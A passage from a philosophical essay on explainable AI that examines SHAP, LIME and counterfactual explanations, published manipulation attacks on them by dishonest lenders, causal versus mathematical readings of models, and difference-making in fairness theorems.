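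The proofs also leave open how often this happens in models that people use. In the loan example, if we fill in unknown features as though they were independent, SHAP gives a credit of 11/24 to income, 1/12 each to low debt and the guarantor, and 0 to postcode. These are the right features, but a user who ignores credits below 0.1 is left with income alone, which does not guarantee approval. The user also can't tell from the credits that low debt and a guarantor can substitute for each other.

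One repair keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with a value $v(S)$ that is 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 if they do not. An irrelevant feature then gets no credit. Any set that guarantees the output contains a minimal sufficient set, which never includes an irrelevant feature, so the set still guarantees the output when that feature is removed. Every relevant feature gets some credit, because adding it makes at least one set sufficient and never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In the four-feature example, the credits become 2/3 for feature 2, 1/6 each for features 1 and 4, and 0 for feature 3. The loan approval example gives the same numbers, with income at 2/3. However, each $v(S)$ now requires a proof of sufficiency, which is usually infeasible without access to the model's internals.

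### A test with known answers

To measure how often explanation methods are wrong, researchers need models whose correct explanations they can compute. In 2025, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues created a benchmark of such models using logical formulas. They generated ten random formulas for each number of variables from three to ten, and trained a neural network on each formula until it made no errors. Every network had twelve input features, so at least two were always irrelevant. They ran each explanation method on every possible input and compared its scores with the features' true degrees of responsibility.

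The table shows the results for formulas with ten variables. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the scores have the right proportions and grows as they move away from them. Some formulas used only AND and OR, while others also used NOT and XOR ("one or the other but not both"). The last column comes from a separate test on AND/OR formulas with a fixed structure. It gives the share of inputs for which the top-ranked features were exactly the relevant ones, by the older definition of relevance that Tritscher and colleagues used.

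| Method | Distance, AND/OR | Distance, with NOT/XOR | Top features exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 | 66% |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 | 47% |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 | 38% |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 | 49% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 | 4% |

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that Slack and colleagues attacked, estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. It did much worse than the other Shapley method at identifying the relevant features, even with only three variables (5% against 70%). Since both methods are meant to compute the same quantity, most of that gap must come from the estimation. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues ran the software at its default settings, and sampling more combinations might have helped.

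Both Shapley methods performed worse when the formulas included XOR. A "yes" on one side of an XOR raises or lowers the output depending on the other side, so averaging tends to cancel its effect, much as it did for feature 4. DeepLift and saliency, which use the network's internals to estimate how its output responds to each input, were less affected.

These are the most useful recent figures for SHAP, but they cover small formulas, and responsibility is a different standard from sufficiency. The comparison did not include LIME or counterfactual explanations.

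### True counterfactuals, badly chosen

Defenders of counterfactual explanations say that they cannot be false, because each one states an output that $b$ actually gives. Sullivan replies that these methods must still choose a few counterfactuals from many, and that the choice relies on some idea of which ones matter. The successful loan applicant might be told only that she would have been refused if her income had been inadequate, which is true, but she would learn nothing about her debt.

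The choice also gives a dishonest lender an opportunity. Many methods look for a counterfactual $x'$ by starting from the applicant's features and moving step by step to reduce

$$\lambda\,(b(x')-1)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here $b$ gives a probability of approval. The first term is small when approval is likely, the second is small when little has changed, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search stops when no small step reduces the total, even if a much better counterfactual lies elsewhere. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this. The search ends far away when it starts from an applicant's real features, but much closer when those features are slightly altered first. In one example, adding half a year to a man's age is enough. A lender could make the alteration only for men and so offer them easier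 ways to get a loan, while an auditor who ran the search on the real data would find similar results for men and women.

They tested four search methods on the German credit data and the crime data. The alteration reduced the required changes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 for credit and 2.3 to 20.1 for crime. The effect was largest with the search method of Wachter and colleagues on the crime data. Before the alteration, the average distance to a better prediction was 35.7 for communities with a Black majority and 35.3 for the others, so the model seemed fair. After it, the distance for the others fell to 1.8. Accuracy on the crime data dropped only from 81.2% to 80.9% in that case, and to 77.9% at worst. DiCE hid the unfairness less well. Its averages for the two groups on the crime data were 49.6 and 42.6 even before the alteration, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

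Slack and colleagues measured these distances from the real features, not the altered ones. The easier change was therefore available to the same communities all along, and the ordinary search missed it. Each counterfactual the search found was true, but the change it described was on average up to twenty times larger than necessary. The attack disproves the claim that the method reports the smallest change.

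Defences exist, but some come with lower accuracy. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage from 20.1 to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model was then only 75.3% accurate. A network with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Letting the search alter fewer features also helped, with little effect on accuracy. In all the attacks, the lender was assumed to know which search method the auditor would use. How well the attacks work without that knowledge is an open question.

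### Sullivan's verdict and the case for the methods

Sullivan concludes that if xAI methods aim at minimalist idealization, "idealization failure" is widespread, because the methods break the rules or do not suit their purpose. She is clearly right about MAP, although almost any short explanation of a complicated model would fail it. Her verdict on ELIMINATION goes further than her evidence, which is mainly classifiers that researchers built to make the methods fail. The Shapley results, which she does not discuss, support her verdict better because they involve no deception.

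The methods may still be good enough for debugging, for which Sullivan thinks PROB could be an appropriate rule. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on this kind of work, such as choosing between two models and improving an untrustworthy one, in simulations and with human subjects. A developer who sees that a classifier of newsgroup posts relies on the word "Posting" can delete the word from some posts and check whether the labels change. A wrong hint wastes a few minutes. She also has no reason to disguise her own classifier, so the attacks matter much less to her than to an outside auditor. Omissions are more dangerous than wrong hints, because she has no prompt to check a feature that never appears in an explanation.

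Sullivan also suggests multiple-model idealization, which here means using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together. She points out that classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and she expects that adding counterfactuals would make a single attack less likely to deceive all three. This is plausible as a temporary measure, but some classifiers built to deceive SHAP also deceived LIME, and a lender who knew that an auditor used all three methods could try to train a model to deceive them all.

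Combining the explanations is the harder problem. Suppose that for the loan approval one method gives income and low debt, another gives income and the guarantor, and a third gives income and postcode. If we keep only the features common to all three, or those given by a majority, we get income alone, which does not guarantee approval. If we keep every feature, we include postcode. The right answer is to treat the first two explanations as alternatives and discard the third, but no way of counting votes will produce it. We would have to test each explanation against $b$, which would make the vote unnecessary.

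## Whether a model's output depends causally on its input

ELIMINATION and the tests for minimal sufficient sets leave out Strevens's requirement that premises and steps be causal. It is unclear whether $b$ meets this requirement, because $b$ can be described in two ways. An auditor who changes "low debt" to "high debt" and runs $b$ again seems to be doing an experiment, which suggests that the input causes the output. But $b$ is also a function, like doubling, and we don't say that 2 causes 4. For testing explanations, it matters which description is right only if the answer changes which features count as difference-makers.

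### Interventions on an input

The case for a causal reading usually starts from the interventionism of the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, $X$ causes $Y$ if, in suitable background conditions, some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ or its probabilities. "Intervention" has a technical meaning here. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, quotes four conditions from Woodward's 2003 book. If $I$ is the intervention, they are roughly:

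1. $I$ causes $X$.
2. $I$ acts as a switch: when it takes certain values, $X$ depends on $I$ alone and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$.
4. $I$ is statistically independent of any cause of $Y$ that reaches $Y$ by a path avoiding $X$.

Suppose an auditor overwrites the postcode on loan applications to see whether it affects the decision. What she types determines the postcode entry regardless of where the applicant lives, so the first two conditions hold. The third would fail if her typing also alerted a loan officer who then overruled the software. The fourth would fail if she entered listed postcodes mainly for people with adequate incomes, because income affects the decision separately.

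The lender's own records have this last fault, which is why the approval rate is much higher for applicants from listed areas than for the rest. If the auditor sets each postcode by tossing a coin, $b$ approves about 37.5% of both groups, so postcode is not a cause of the decision.

In earlier work, Buijsman had used Woodward's account to explain models, as had Watson and Floridi. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser built a method on it in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020), because they think good explanations point to "difference-makers" in the interventionist sense. Their method needs a dataset that lists, for each picture, the network's prediction and features people can recognize, such as the colour of a bird's wing feathers. A search algorithm tests which features are still correlated with the prediction when others are held fixed, and draws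 a graph of possible causes. The method assumes that an image's content may cause the prediction, but never the reverse.

Given the loan records, the algorithm would find no link between postcode and the decision, because the two are independent among applicants with the same income. If the records left out income, it would list postcode as a possible cause and indicate that an unmeasured common factor might explain the correlation. The method explains how predictions vary in general, so it could not show whether our applicant's low debt or her guarantor secured the loan. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that simulating interventions directly, where possible, may be more informative than searching records.

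### Signals and numbers

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reach a causal reading through a different argument in *What is Interpretability?*. They argue that several existing theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks, including Wesley Salmon's, on which we explain an event by citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process, such as a sound wave, can carry a mark or its own structure continuously through space and time. Processes interact when they meet and their structure changes as a result, as when one sound wave interferes with another in noise cancellation.

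They apply this to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. They call feeding in the image and the operations of each layer causal processes, and the signals between nodes and layers causal interactions. These labels seem reversed under Salmon's definitions, because the signals travel and the nodes are where they meet.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that such causal talk is "purely analogical", because the nodes pass on approximations of real numbers, and numbers are not physical quantities. He agrees that genuine causal processes occur in the computer's circuits, but thinks nobody could match them with the operations in a network's hidden layers. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of an algorithm involves different physical elements. Erasmus and colleagues themselves treat the hardware as elementary and end their explanation at the network's architecture.

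Páez is right that numbers do not travel through space, but his doubt about the hardware is too strong. Engineers design circuits so that their states correspond to numbers, and without that correspondence nobody could read an answer off a computer. Different runs may use different memory cells, but we can explain an output by saying that some cell held the applicant's income without specifying which, just as Strevens explains the intruder's death by mentioning a scimitar without saying whose it was.

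Páez also claims that there is no direct access to a network's hidden layers. This is true for an outsider studying a secret model, but a developer can print every weight. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the opposite point about artificial networks, that only the amount of computation the tools require limits what researchers can observe and test. The paper also offers an account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and discusses the requirement that the causal relations among the system's parts have the same structure as the steps of the computation. Such an account would supply the link between circuits and calculations that Páez thinks is missing.

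### Models as abstract objects

In the chapter that quotes Woodward's conditions, Buijsman argues against reading models causally. The argument has three premises:

1. A machine-learning model is a function, or a piece of software that computes one.
2. Functions and software are abstract objects.
3. Abstract objects do not stand in causal relations.

It follows that, strictly speaking, there are no causes in a model, only in the machines that run it.

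Buijsman supports the first premise by noting that textbooks present machine learning as fitting a function to pairs of inputs and outputs. Some explanation methods also work directly on that function, for example by highlighting the pixels where it is steepest.

The second premise draws on the ontology of software, which asks what kind of thing a program is. In 1999 Timothy Colburn called software a "concrete abstraction" because it needs both a language to describe it and hardware to execute it. Buijsman finds it hard to see how one thing can be both abstract and concrete. He prefers later accounts that treat software as an abstract artifact, something people create for a purpose but that is not identical to any copy on a particular computer. One reason is that a computer can execute a program incorrectly, so the program must set a standard of correctness that is separate from what the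 computer actually does.

These two kinds of abstract object differ in a way that affects the third premise. If programmers create software, they cause it to exist, so at least some abstract objects have causes. A function, however, has no date of creation, so the lender's rule already assigned "approve" to our applicant's four answers before any banks existed.

The more serious problem is that "output" can mean either a value or an event, and the premises concern the value, while people ask about the event. That $b$ assigns a particular value to an input is a mathematical fact. The word "approve" appearing on a screen on Tuesday is an event with causes, just as a violinist causes the sounds at a concert even if the sonata is abstract. Buijsman accepts that the machine's steps have causes, so his argument does not rule out causal explanations of the event. If a memory fault made the computer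 refuse our applicant, the explanation would have to mention the fault. The function could not explain the refusal, because its value for her is "approve".

Buijsman still wants to keep the methods that rely on interventions, so he checks how much of Woodward's definition survives without the word "cause":

1. The first condition now requires only that we consider a situation in which the input is different.
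2. The second holds because we choose the new value, which therefore no longer depends on anything outside the model.
3. The third holds because a changed input can affect the output only through the function.
4. The fourth holds as long as the change is unrelated to other parts of the model.

He applies the same check to changes in the training data, which affect the learned function only through the training procedure. He concludes that changes to a model meet every criterion for an intervention except that of being causal. Structural equations, which specify how variables depend on one another, can therefore describe a model even if the dependence is not causal.

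The check succeeds, though partly because the conditions have so little left to do. Woodward needs the fourth because an experimenter's choices may be correlated with other causes, as the auditor's might have been. When we calculate $b$ for an input, we specify every feature ourselves, so nothing can interfere unnoticed. (Buijsman's main worry is that an equation, unlike a cause, has no obvious direction, which is a problem for mathematical explanations generally.)

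Recent technical work uses causal language. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a deterministic structural causal model, with one equation per layer, and treats an intervention as a change to one or more equations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) represents both networks and hypotheses about their algorithms as causal models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, describe research on the internal workings of networks as an attempt to understand networks through causal explanations. This usage is weak evidence for the causal reading, because if Buijsman is right, researchers could stop calling these equations and interventions causal without changing them.

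### Multiplying the postcode by zero

The readings are easier to compare on a program in which a feature influences the machine but never the answer. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let the lender's program calculate

$$\text{score}=\text{income}\times\max(\text{low debt},\ \text{guarantor})+0\times\text{postcode}.$$

The model approves the loan if the score is 1, so it computes the lender's rule. Suppose the processor also fetches the postcode from memory on every run, multiplies it by zero and adds the result to the score. A different postcode would change the charges in the memory and might slightly change the chip's power use, but the score would be the same.

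On a process view like Salmon's, the postcode seems to belong in the explanation. Its signal travels continuously from the memory to the circuit that multiplies, carrying any mark made by changing the entry. There it interacts with the signal for zero, and the result goes into the score. A defender of the view could reply that the mark is lost in the multiplication, so the postcode's influence ends there. But this excludes the postcode because changing it would not change the score, which is the interventionist's reason.

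Erasmus and colleagues allow an explanation to include irrelevant detail. In their example, someone explains why salt dissolves but adds claims about "hexed" salt (salt under a spell). They say that the addition may make a deductive explanation much worse, but that it is still a deductive explanation. That standard is too lenient for an applicant who wants to know whether her postcode mattered.

For an interventionist, whether the postcode is a cause depends on the effect. The postcode causes part of what is in the machine's memory, because changing the entry changes the charges there, but it does not cause the approval, because changing it never alters the score, whatever the other features are. If she changes several features at once, she must use minimal change sets, or postcode would count as part of a cause whenever she changed it together with income. These answers stay the same if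 we adopt Buijsman's reading and speak only of dependence.

Causal entailment also excludes the postcode, because the approval still follows when we loosen the premise "the postcode entry was 1" to "the postcode entry was 0 or 1". The causal requirement on premises allows a premise about the postcode, as it allows one about a bystander's gravity, because the postcode had a slight physical influence on the machine.

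Deleting the premise altogether would remove too much, because the entry could then be blank. Many programs represent a missing number by a value called "not a number", and in standard computer arithmetic for decimals, zero times this value is also "not a number". The score would then not equal 1, so the program would refuse the loan. So it mattered that the entry was a valid number, but not which number it was.

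The earlier tests on $b$ miss this difference-maker because we defined $b$ only for yes/no answers. If we add "blank" to the permitted inputs, a purely mathematical test finds it too. Thinking about the physical run helped us notice an input we had left out, but the dependence is a property of the function the program computes.

### The function, its training and a run

Páez distinguishes explaining a single prediction from explaining the whole function a model computes. Buijsman also asks why training produced that function rather than another. A single prediction can be either a value of the function or an event on a machine. The label "causal" may therefore matter when explaining one of these things but not another.

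If we treat the model as a mathematical function, whether its output depends causally on its input doesn't affect what we conclude about any feature. We can work out which features can change the output, alone or together, without running any machine. Strevens needed causal influence to exclude the European horn, but we can exclude a postcode that always matches income without mentioning causes, by considering combinations of postcode and income that never occur.

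Training happens over time, so it is natural to describe it in causal terms. Buijsman gives the example of face recognition that worked much less well for people with darker skin because the training data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces. Making the data more representative reduced the gap significantly. The difference-maker is a property of the dataset rather than of any one photograph.

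A feature can therefore affect how a model was developed without affecting its decisions. Suppose an earlier version of the lender's model relied on postcode, and its developers noticed and retrained it with the postcode's weight fixed at zero. Postcode then helps explain why the model has that weight, but it doesn't help explain the model's decisions, because none of them depends on it.

Training can also be described as a function from data and settings to a trained model. If we retrain on altered data, we learn the same thing about the data's role whether or not we call the dependence causal. The physical process matters for finer details, because two runs with the same data and settings can produce slightly different weights. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors, so only the particular training run can explain those differences.

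For a single run, the causal reading can change whether a feature counts as explanatory. Suppose the lender switches to the software that looks for a guarantor only if the debt is high. Our applicant's debt is not high, so the software never reads the guarantor entry. Income and guarantor are still a minimal sufficient set for $b$, but they do not causally entail this approval, because the guarantor had no influence on it. Excluding the guarantor relies on the clause that Strevens added to exclude the grandmother's resolution. The program that calculates a score uses both debt and guarantor in every calculation, so this reason for excluding the guarantor does not apply there.

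However, the abstract reading can make the same distinction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) separates a task, which is a function from inputs to outputs, from an algorithm, which it represents as a causal model with intermediate variables. An algorithm must produce the task's outputs when it runs normally, but it also determines what would happen if someone altered an intermediate value. The lender's two programs perform the same task with different algorithms. Someone who thinks algorithms are abstract can still see that the second one never reaches the guarantor step for this applicant. The verdict changes because we now consider the steps between input and output, whether or not we call them causes.

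The physical machine can even be a misleading guide to those steps. Many processors start running a branch of a program before establishing whether it is needed, and discard the results if it is not. The processor might therefore fetch the guarantor entry even though the program never uses it. The entry would then influence the machine's state, as the postcode did in the first program, without affecting the decision.

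Strevens's theory allows an explanation of the run that omits such physical detail. We can put "the computer correctly executes this program" into the framework of presupposed facts and test only the applicant's features. Páez objects to deductive explanations of networks on the grounds that a list of a network's weights is not a law of nature. Presupposing correct execution also weakens this objection, because the laws that causal entailment requires are those governing the circuits, and the framework can presuppose that the circuits work. Strevens would rank this explanation below one that traces the approval to physics, but an applicant has little use for the physics unless the computer has malfunctioned.

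## Difference-making when the dependence is mathematical

The lender's rule assigns "approve" to an applicant with four "yes" answers. A rule that assigned a different value to that input would be a different rule. So if we read $b(x)=\text{approve}$ as a statement about a mathematical function, it is a necessary truth, like 2 + 2 = 4.

Any test that removes premises faces the vacuity problem when the conclusion is a necessary truth. Premises entail a conclusion if they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A necessary truth cannot be false, so it follows from any premises, or from none. A mathematical function's value for a given input could not have been different. If we start with the applicant's income, debt, guarantor and postcode and delete them one at a time, it still follows after every deletion that the function's value for this input is "approve". All four premises are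 therefore eliminated, and by this test none of them, including her income, makes a difference.

### Explaining a fact that could have been false

The way out is to explain a different fact. "The lender's software approved this applicant" is contingent, meaning that it could have been false, because she might have had other features and the lender might have installed another model. Let $f$ be the function that the lender's rule defines. If we presuppose that the computer works correctly, five premises entail the approval:

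1. Her income is adequate.
2. Her debt is low.
3. She has a guarantor.
4. Her postcode is listed.
5. The installed model computes $f$.

Elimination now works as before, leaving one of the two minimal sufficient sets, such as income and low debt, together with the premise about the model.

We could add a sixth premise, that $f$ has the value "approve" for four "yes" answers. Elimination would remove it, because the other five entail the approval. The same is true of any theorem we add, so a mathematical truth never qualifies as a difference-maker under elimination.

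The repair needs two precautions. One is to delete what we can before loosening premise 5. Suppose we loosen it first, so that it says only that the installed model approves applicants with four "yes" answers. The approval still follows, but we can no longer delete postcode, because some models that fit the looser premise would refuse the same woman at an unlisted address. Postcode then counts as a difference-maker even though the installed model ignores it. If we delete postcode and guarantor first, we can loosen premise 5 to "the installed model approves everyone with adequate income and low debt", and postcode doesn't count as a difference-maker.

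A preference for generality doesn't settle which order is right. Of the 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, 32,768 approve an applicant with four "yes" answers, and 4,096 approve all four kinds of applicant with adequate income and low debt. So the explanation that cites postcode covers 32,768 combinations of function and applicant, while the other covers 4 × 4,096, or 16,384. The better reason to reject the postcode explanation is that the applicant is asking about the model the lender actually used. For her question, premise 5 therefore belongs in the framework of facts that we hold fixed.

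The other precaution is to limit the premises we start from. In the story of the poisoned sultan, an "either/or" premise made a courtier's sneeze essential to the derivation. We can do the same with postcode by replacing "her income is adequate" with "her postcode is listed" and "either her postcode is not listed or her income is adequate". Both new premises are true, and together they entail that her income is adequate, but postcode is now essential. Strevens blocked the sneeze by requiring every step to match a causal link. A purely mathematical test has no causal links, so it must instead allow just one premise for each feature, giving only that feature's value, and one for the model. ELIMINATION already has this restriction because it removes features rather than sentences.

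The repair does not work for some questions. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies explanations by the part of machine learning they explain and the part they use to explain it. One type uses a trained model to explain a single output, and another uses the model and its training to explain the function. The repair works for the second type when we ask why the lender's model computes $f$ rather than some other function, since different training could have produced a different one. But we might also ask why, under $f$, having a guarantor never counts against an applicant. No fact about the lender, the data or the training affects the answer, because $f$ has this property in every possible situation. The vacuity problem therefore returns.

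### Supposing that the mathematics were different

We could ask what would have happened if a mathematical fact had been false, instead of removing it. The standard theory of counterfactuals, due to the philosopher David Lewis, gives no useful answer. As Schaffer states it, "if $p$ were true, $q$ would be true" holds when some possible world with both $p$ and $q$ is closer to ours than any with $p$ and not $q$. It also holds if there are no possible worlds with $p$, so if $p$ is impossible, the conditional is true whatever $q$ is. On this theory, "if 13 were not prime, the lender would go bankrupt" and "if 13 were not prime, the lender would prosper" are both true.

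Philosophers call conditionals with impossible "if" clauses counterpossibles. In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) try to make some of them false by adding impossible worlds, where mathematical falsehoods are true. In the definition that Buijsman quotes, "if $A$ were true, $B$ would be true" holds if some world, possible or impossible, with both $A$ and $B$ is more similar to ours than any such world with $A$ and not $B$. A conditional about 13 can then be false, if we can say which impossible worlds are most similar to ours.

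We can consider a different input to a model without appealing to impossible worlds. "If her income had been inadequate, the software would have refused her" changes the applicant's record but not the mathematics, so we can check it by looking up another row in the table for $f$ or running the software again. "If the model had approved people with inadequate incomes" is ambiguous. It describes a possible situation if it means that the lender had installed another function, but it is a counterpossible if it means that $f$ itself had a different value. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP consider only changes to inputs, so they don't need impossible worlds.

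Difference-making is harder to test when the explanation relies on a theorem. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) propose three steps for evaluating any counterfactual: hold some facts fixed, "twiddle" another, and see what follows for the rest. Their main example is North American cicadas with 13-year life cycles. Because 13 is prime, these cicadas coincide only with predators whose cycles last 1 or 13 years. If 13 had 2 and 6 as factors, the cicadas would also meet predators with cycles of 2 and 6 years, and 13 years would no longer be the best length.

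When we suppose that a mathematical fact is different, Baron and colleagues advise holding fixed as much of mathematics as we can without contradiction. If we supposed that 5 + 7 were 13 but still held fixed that 5 + 7 is 12, then 12 would equal 13, 0 would equal 1, and all numbers would be the same. They compare this to reasoning that if John had worn his blue jacket instead of the green one he wore, blue would be green. For the cicadas, they replace multiplication with an operation ×\* that gives the same results except that 2 ×\* 6 = 13.

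Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that this already leads to a contradiction. The new operation still gives 2 ×\* 3 = 6, 2 ×\* 2 = 4 and 4 ×\* 3 = 12, so 2 ×\* 2 ×\* 3 is both 13 and 12. But the two results come from different groupings, 2 ×\* (2 ×\* 3) = 13 and (2 ×\* 2) ×\* 3 = 12, and they conflict only if the operation is associative, meaning that the grouping of factors makes no difference. Baron and colleagues could avoid the contradiction by giving up associativity. They would then lose a basic law of multiplication, as well as the rule that 2 × 6 is two more than 2 × 5, in order to change one fact about 13. Kasirzadeh is right that the change spreads, and that the advice to keep as much as possible doesn't settle which laws to keep.

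Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, objects that the change alters the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the number we started with. Baron and colleagues can reply that 17 would still come between 16 and 18 even if it were not prime. This reply is less convincing for $f$, because a function of four yes/no features consists of its 16 values, and changing one of them gives a different one of the 65,536 possible functions.

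Comparing a mathematical object with others that exist is usually simpler than supposing something impossible about it. The 2020 paper by Baron and colleagues discusses why the product of any three consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 6. The explanation is that at least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. To show that the even number matters, they suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 is even. Kasirzadeh replies that 504 is 2 × 252, so this supposition may imply that 2 itself is odd. We could instead look at three consecutive odd numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7. Exactly one of them is still a multiple of 3, but their product is 105, which is not divisible by 6, so the even number was needed.

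We can answer the question about guarantors in the same way. We can write $f$ using only AND and OR, and in any such function, changing an input from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. If we also allow NOT, it sometimes does, as in "approve if income is adequate and there is NOT a guarantor". So in an argument about functions in general, we can delete the premise that the formula includes income, but not the premise that it lacks NOT. However, the explanation depends on which properties of $f$ we list at the start. Starting with its table of 16 values would give a different explanation, and elimination provides no way to choose between these starting points.

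### Which way the explanation runs

An applicant's income helps to explain her approval, but not the other way around. Equations have no such direction. Methods that search for counterfactual explanations, for example, start from a desired output and calculate an input that would produce it. Buijsman adds that researchers can often work out what data a model learned from, even without full access to the model. If explaining something consists in showing what depends on what, we need to say why explanations run only from input to output.

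One answer appeals to indeterminacy. Jansson and Saatsi (2017), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, require the explanatory factors to determine the fact they explain, and Baron and colleagues give a similar answer. In the loan example, four "yes" answers determine the approval, but the approval doesn't determine the answers, because six of the sixteen possible inputs lead to approval.

This works for $f$ only because several inputs share an output. Suppose a lender sets the interest rate at 10% minus one percentage point for every £10,000 of income. Each rate then corresponds to exactly one income, so the rate also determines the income. But we would still explain the rate by the income, not the other way around.

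Marc Lange (2019) raises a related objection in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*. He argues that explanation can run one way where counterfactual dependence runs both ways, and that several accounts, including Jansson and Saatsi's, cannot explain why. Buijsman reports two of Lange's examples. In the first, a thrown rock breaks a window. It seems true that the window would have stayed whole without the throw. But it also seems true that if the window had stayed whole, nobody would have thrown the rock, since the alternatives, such as bullet-proof glass, would depart further from the facts. In the second, a mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, but each child gets seven and two are left over. We can reason in either direction between the total and this result. If each child had received eight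 with none left over, there would have been 24 strawberries.

Buijsman thinks that explanation methods make the difficulty worse, because with a precise enough measure of distance they return a single closest input. The loan example supports this. If we measure distance by the number of features that change, exactly one refused applicant is closest to ours, the one with an inadequate income and otherwise identical answers. So "if the software had refused her, her income would have been inadequate" is true on this measure. This removes the indeterminacy, but her approval still doesn't explain her income.

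Buijsman's own answer relies on the order in which software runs. A program computes its output from its input step by step, and an early step cannot use a value that a later step has not yet calculated. Changing the input can change the output, but overwriting the output during a run does not change the input. This order is part of the program's specification, so Buijsman can appeal to it even though he regards models as abstract objects.

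I think this is right for explanations of outputs, though the direction of explanation depends on the particular program. For example, software that recommends how to get a loan might take "approve" as its input and calculate an income of £45,000. The desired decision then explains the recommended income, but not what anyone actually earns. If we are explaining a decision as an event on a machine, we don't need a special account of direction, because the physical process that produced the decision already has one. The question doesn't arise for ELIMINATION, because it tests only input features as candidates.

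Buijsman admits that his answer does not cover every mathematical explanation of machine learning. Some explanations concern what no model could do, whatever program it runs, so there is no sequence of steps to give them a direction. He concludes that different non-causal explanations probably get their direction from different sources. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, proposes looking for the direction in the wider theory within which someone offers the explanation.

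### Three fairness conditions

The clearest example of a limit on all models is a fairness theorem that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2016. In the version that Buijsman quotes, a test estimates each person's risk of carrying a disease, and more women than men are carriers. At least one of three undesirable things must then be true: the estimates are too high or too low overall for one sex, the average estimate differs between healthy men and healthy women, or the average estimate differs between male and female carriers.

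A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the share of carriers in a group, $s_1$ the average estimate for carriers and $s_0$ the average for everyone else. If the estimates are right on average for the group, then

$$p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0=p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-p)\,s_0=p\,(1-s_1).$$

Suppose $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the same for women and men. If $s_0$ is above zero, only one value of $p$ satisfies the equation, so the two groups must have the same share of carriers. If $s_0$ is zero, $s_1$ must be 1 and the test is perfect. So if the groups have different shares of carriers, an imperfect test must violate at least one condition.

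For instance, suppose 20% of women and 10% of men are carriers, and the test gives carriers an average estimate of 60% and non-carriers an average of 10%. The overall average for women is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which is correct. For men it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%, but the true rate is 10%. Correcting the men's average means lowering the estimates for male carriers or male non-carriers, and either change breaks one of the other conditions.

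Buijsman's summary lists different conditions, for tests with only yes-or-no results: both groups must have the same share of "yes" results, the same rate of correct "yes" results among carriers, and the same rate of correct "no" results among non-carriers. These conditions also conflict, but the exceptions are different. When the groups have unequal shares of carriers, a perfect test gives them unequal shares of "yes" results, so it breaks the first condition, although it meets all of Kleinberg's. In that case, only a useless test, which gives "yes" results equally often for carriers and non-carriers, can meet all three of Buijsman's conditions.

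Lange calls explanations of this kind explanations by constraint. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) holds that the explanatory facts are necessary in a stronger sense than causal laws, because they concern the framework of any possible causal relation. No change in the laws of physics would let the mother divide her 23 strawberries evenly among her three children, or let a developer satisfy Kleinberg's conditions for these two groups with an imperfect test.

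What counts as a difference-maker here depends on what we want to explain. Elimination is again vacuous if we want to explain the theorem, but it works well if we want to explain why a particular test broke at least one condition. We can delete the test's features, its training data and the skill of its developers, and loosen the groups' shares of carriers from "20% and 10%" to "different". This leaves two premises, that the groups have different shares of carriers and that the test is imperfect. The theorem is never among the remaining premises, since elimination deletes all necessary truths.

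The theorem also does not determine which condition a test violates. That depends on how the developers built the test, and they could have chosen otherwise. A lender whose model treats two groups differently can cite the theorem to explain why some condition had to fail, but not why one condition failed rather than another.

For Lange, the mathematical fact explains the failure, whereas under elimination the unequal shares and the test's errors explain it. Buijsman tries to fit the theorem into a counterfactual account by saying that without the constraint, things would presumably have been different. But the calculation above uses little more than the definition of an average, and it is hard to say what else would hold if averages worked differently. The counterfactual "If the shares had been equal, one test could have met all three conditions" is far more informative, and it isn't a counterpossible.

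Jansson and Saatsi use the strawberry example to defend this view. The mother's failure depends on how many strawberries she has, since she would have succeeded with 21 or 24. Suppose we knew that her failure with 23 was mathematically necessary, but knew nothing about other numbers. They doubt that we would then have an explanation. Learning that 24 would have worked would give us a thin explanation, and learning the general rule about multiples of three would give us a good one. Her failure is equally necessary in all three cases, so necessity cannot be what improves the explanation.

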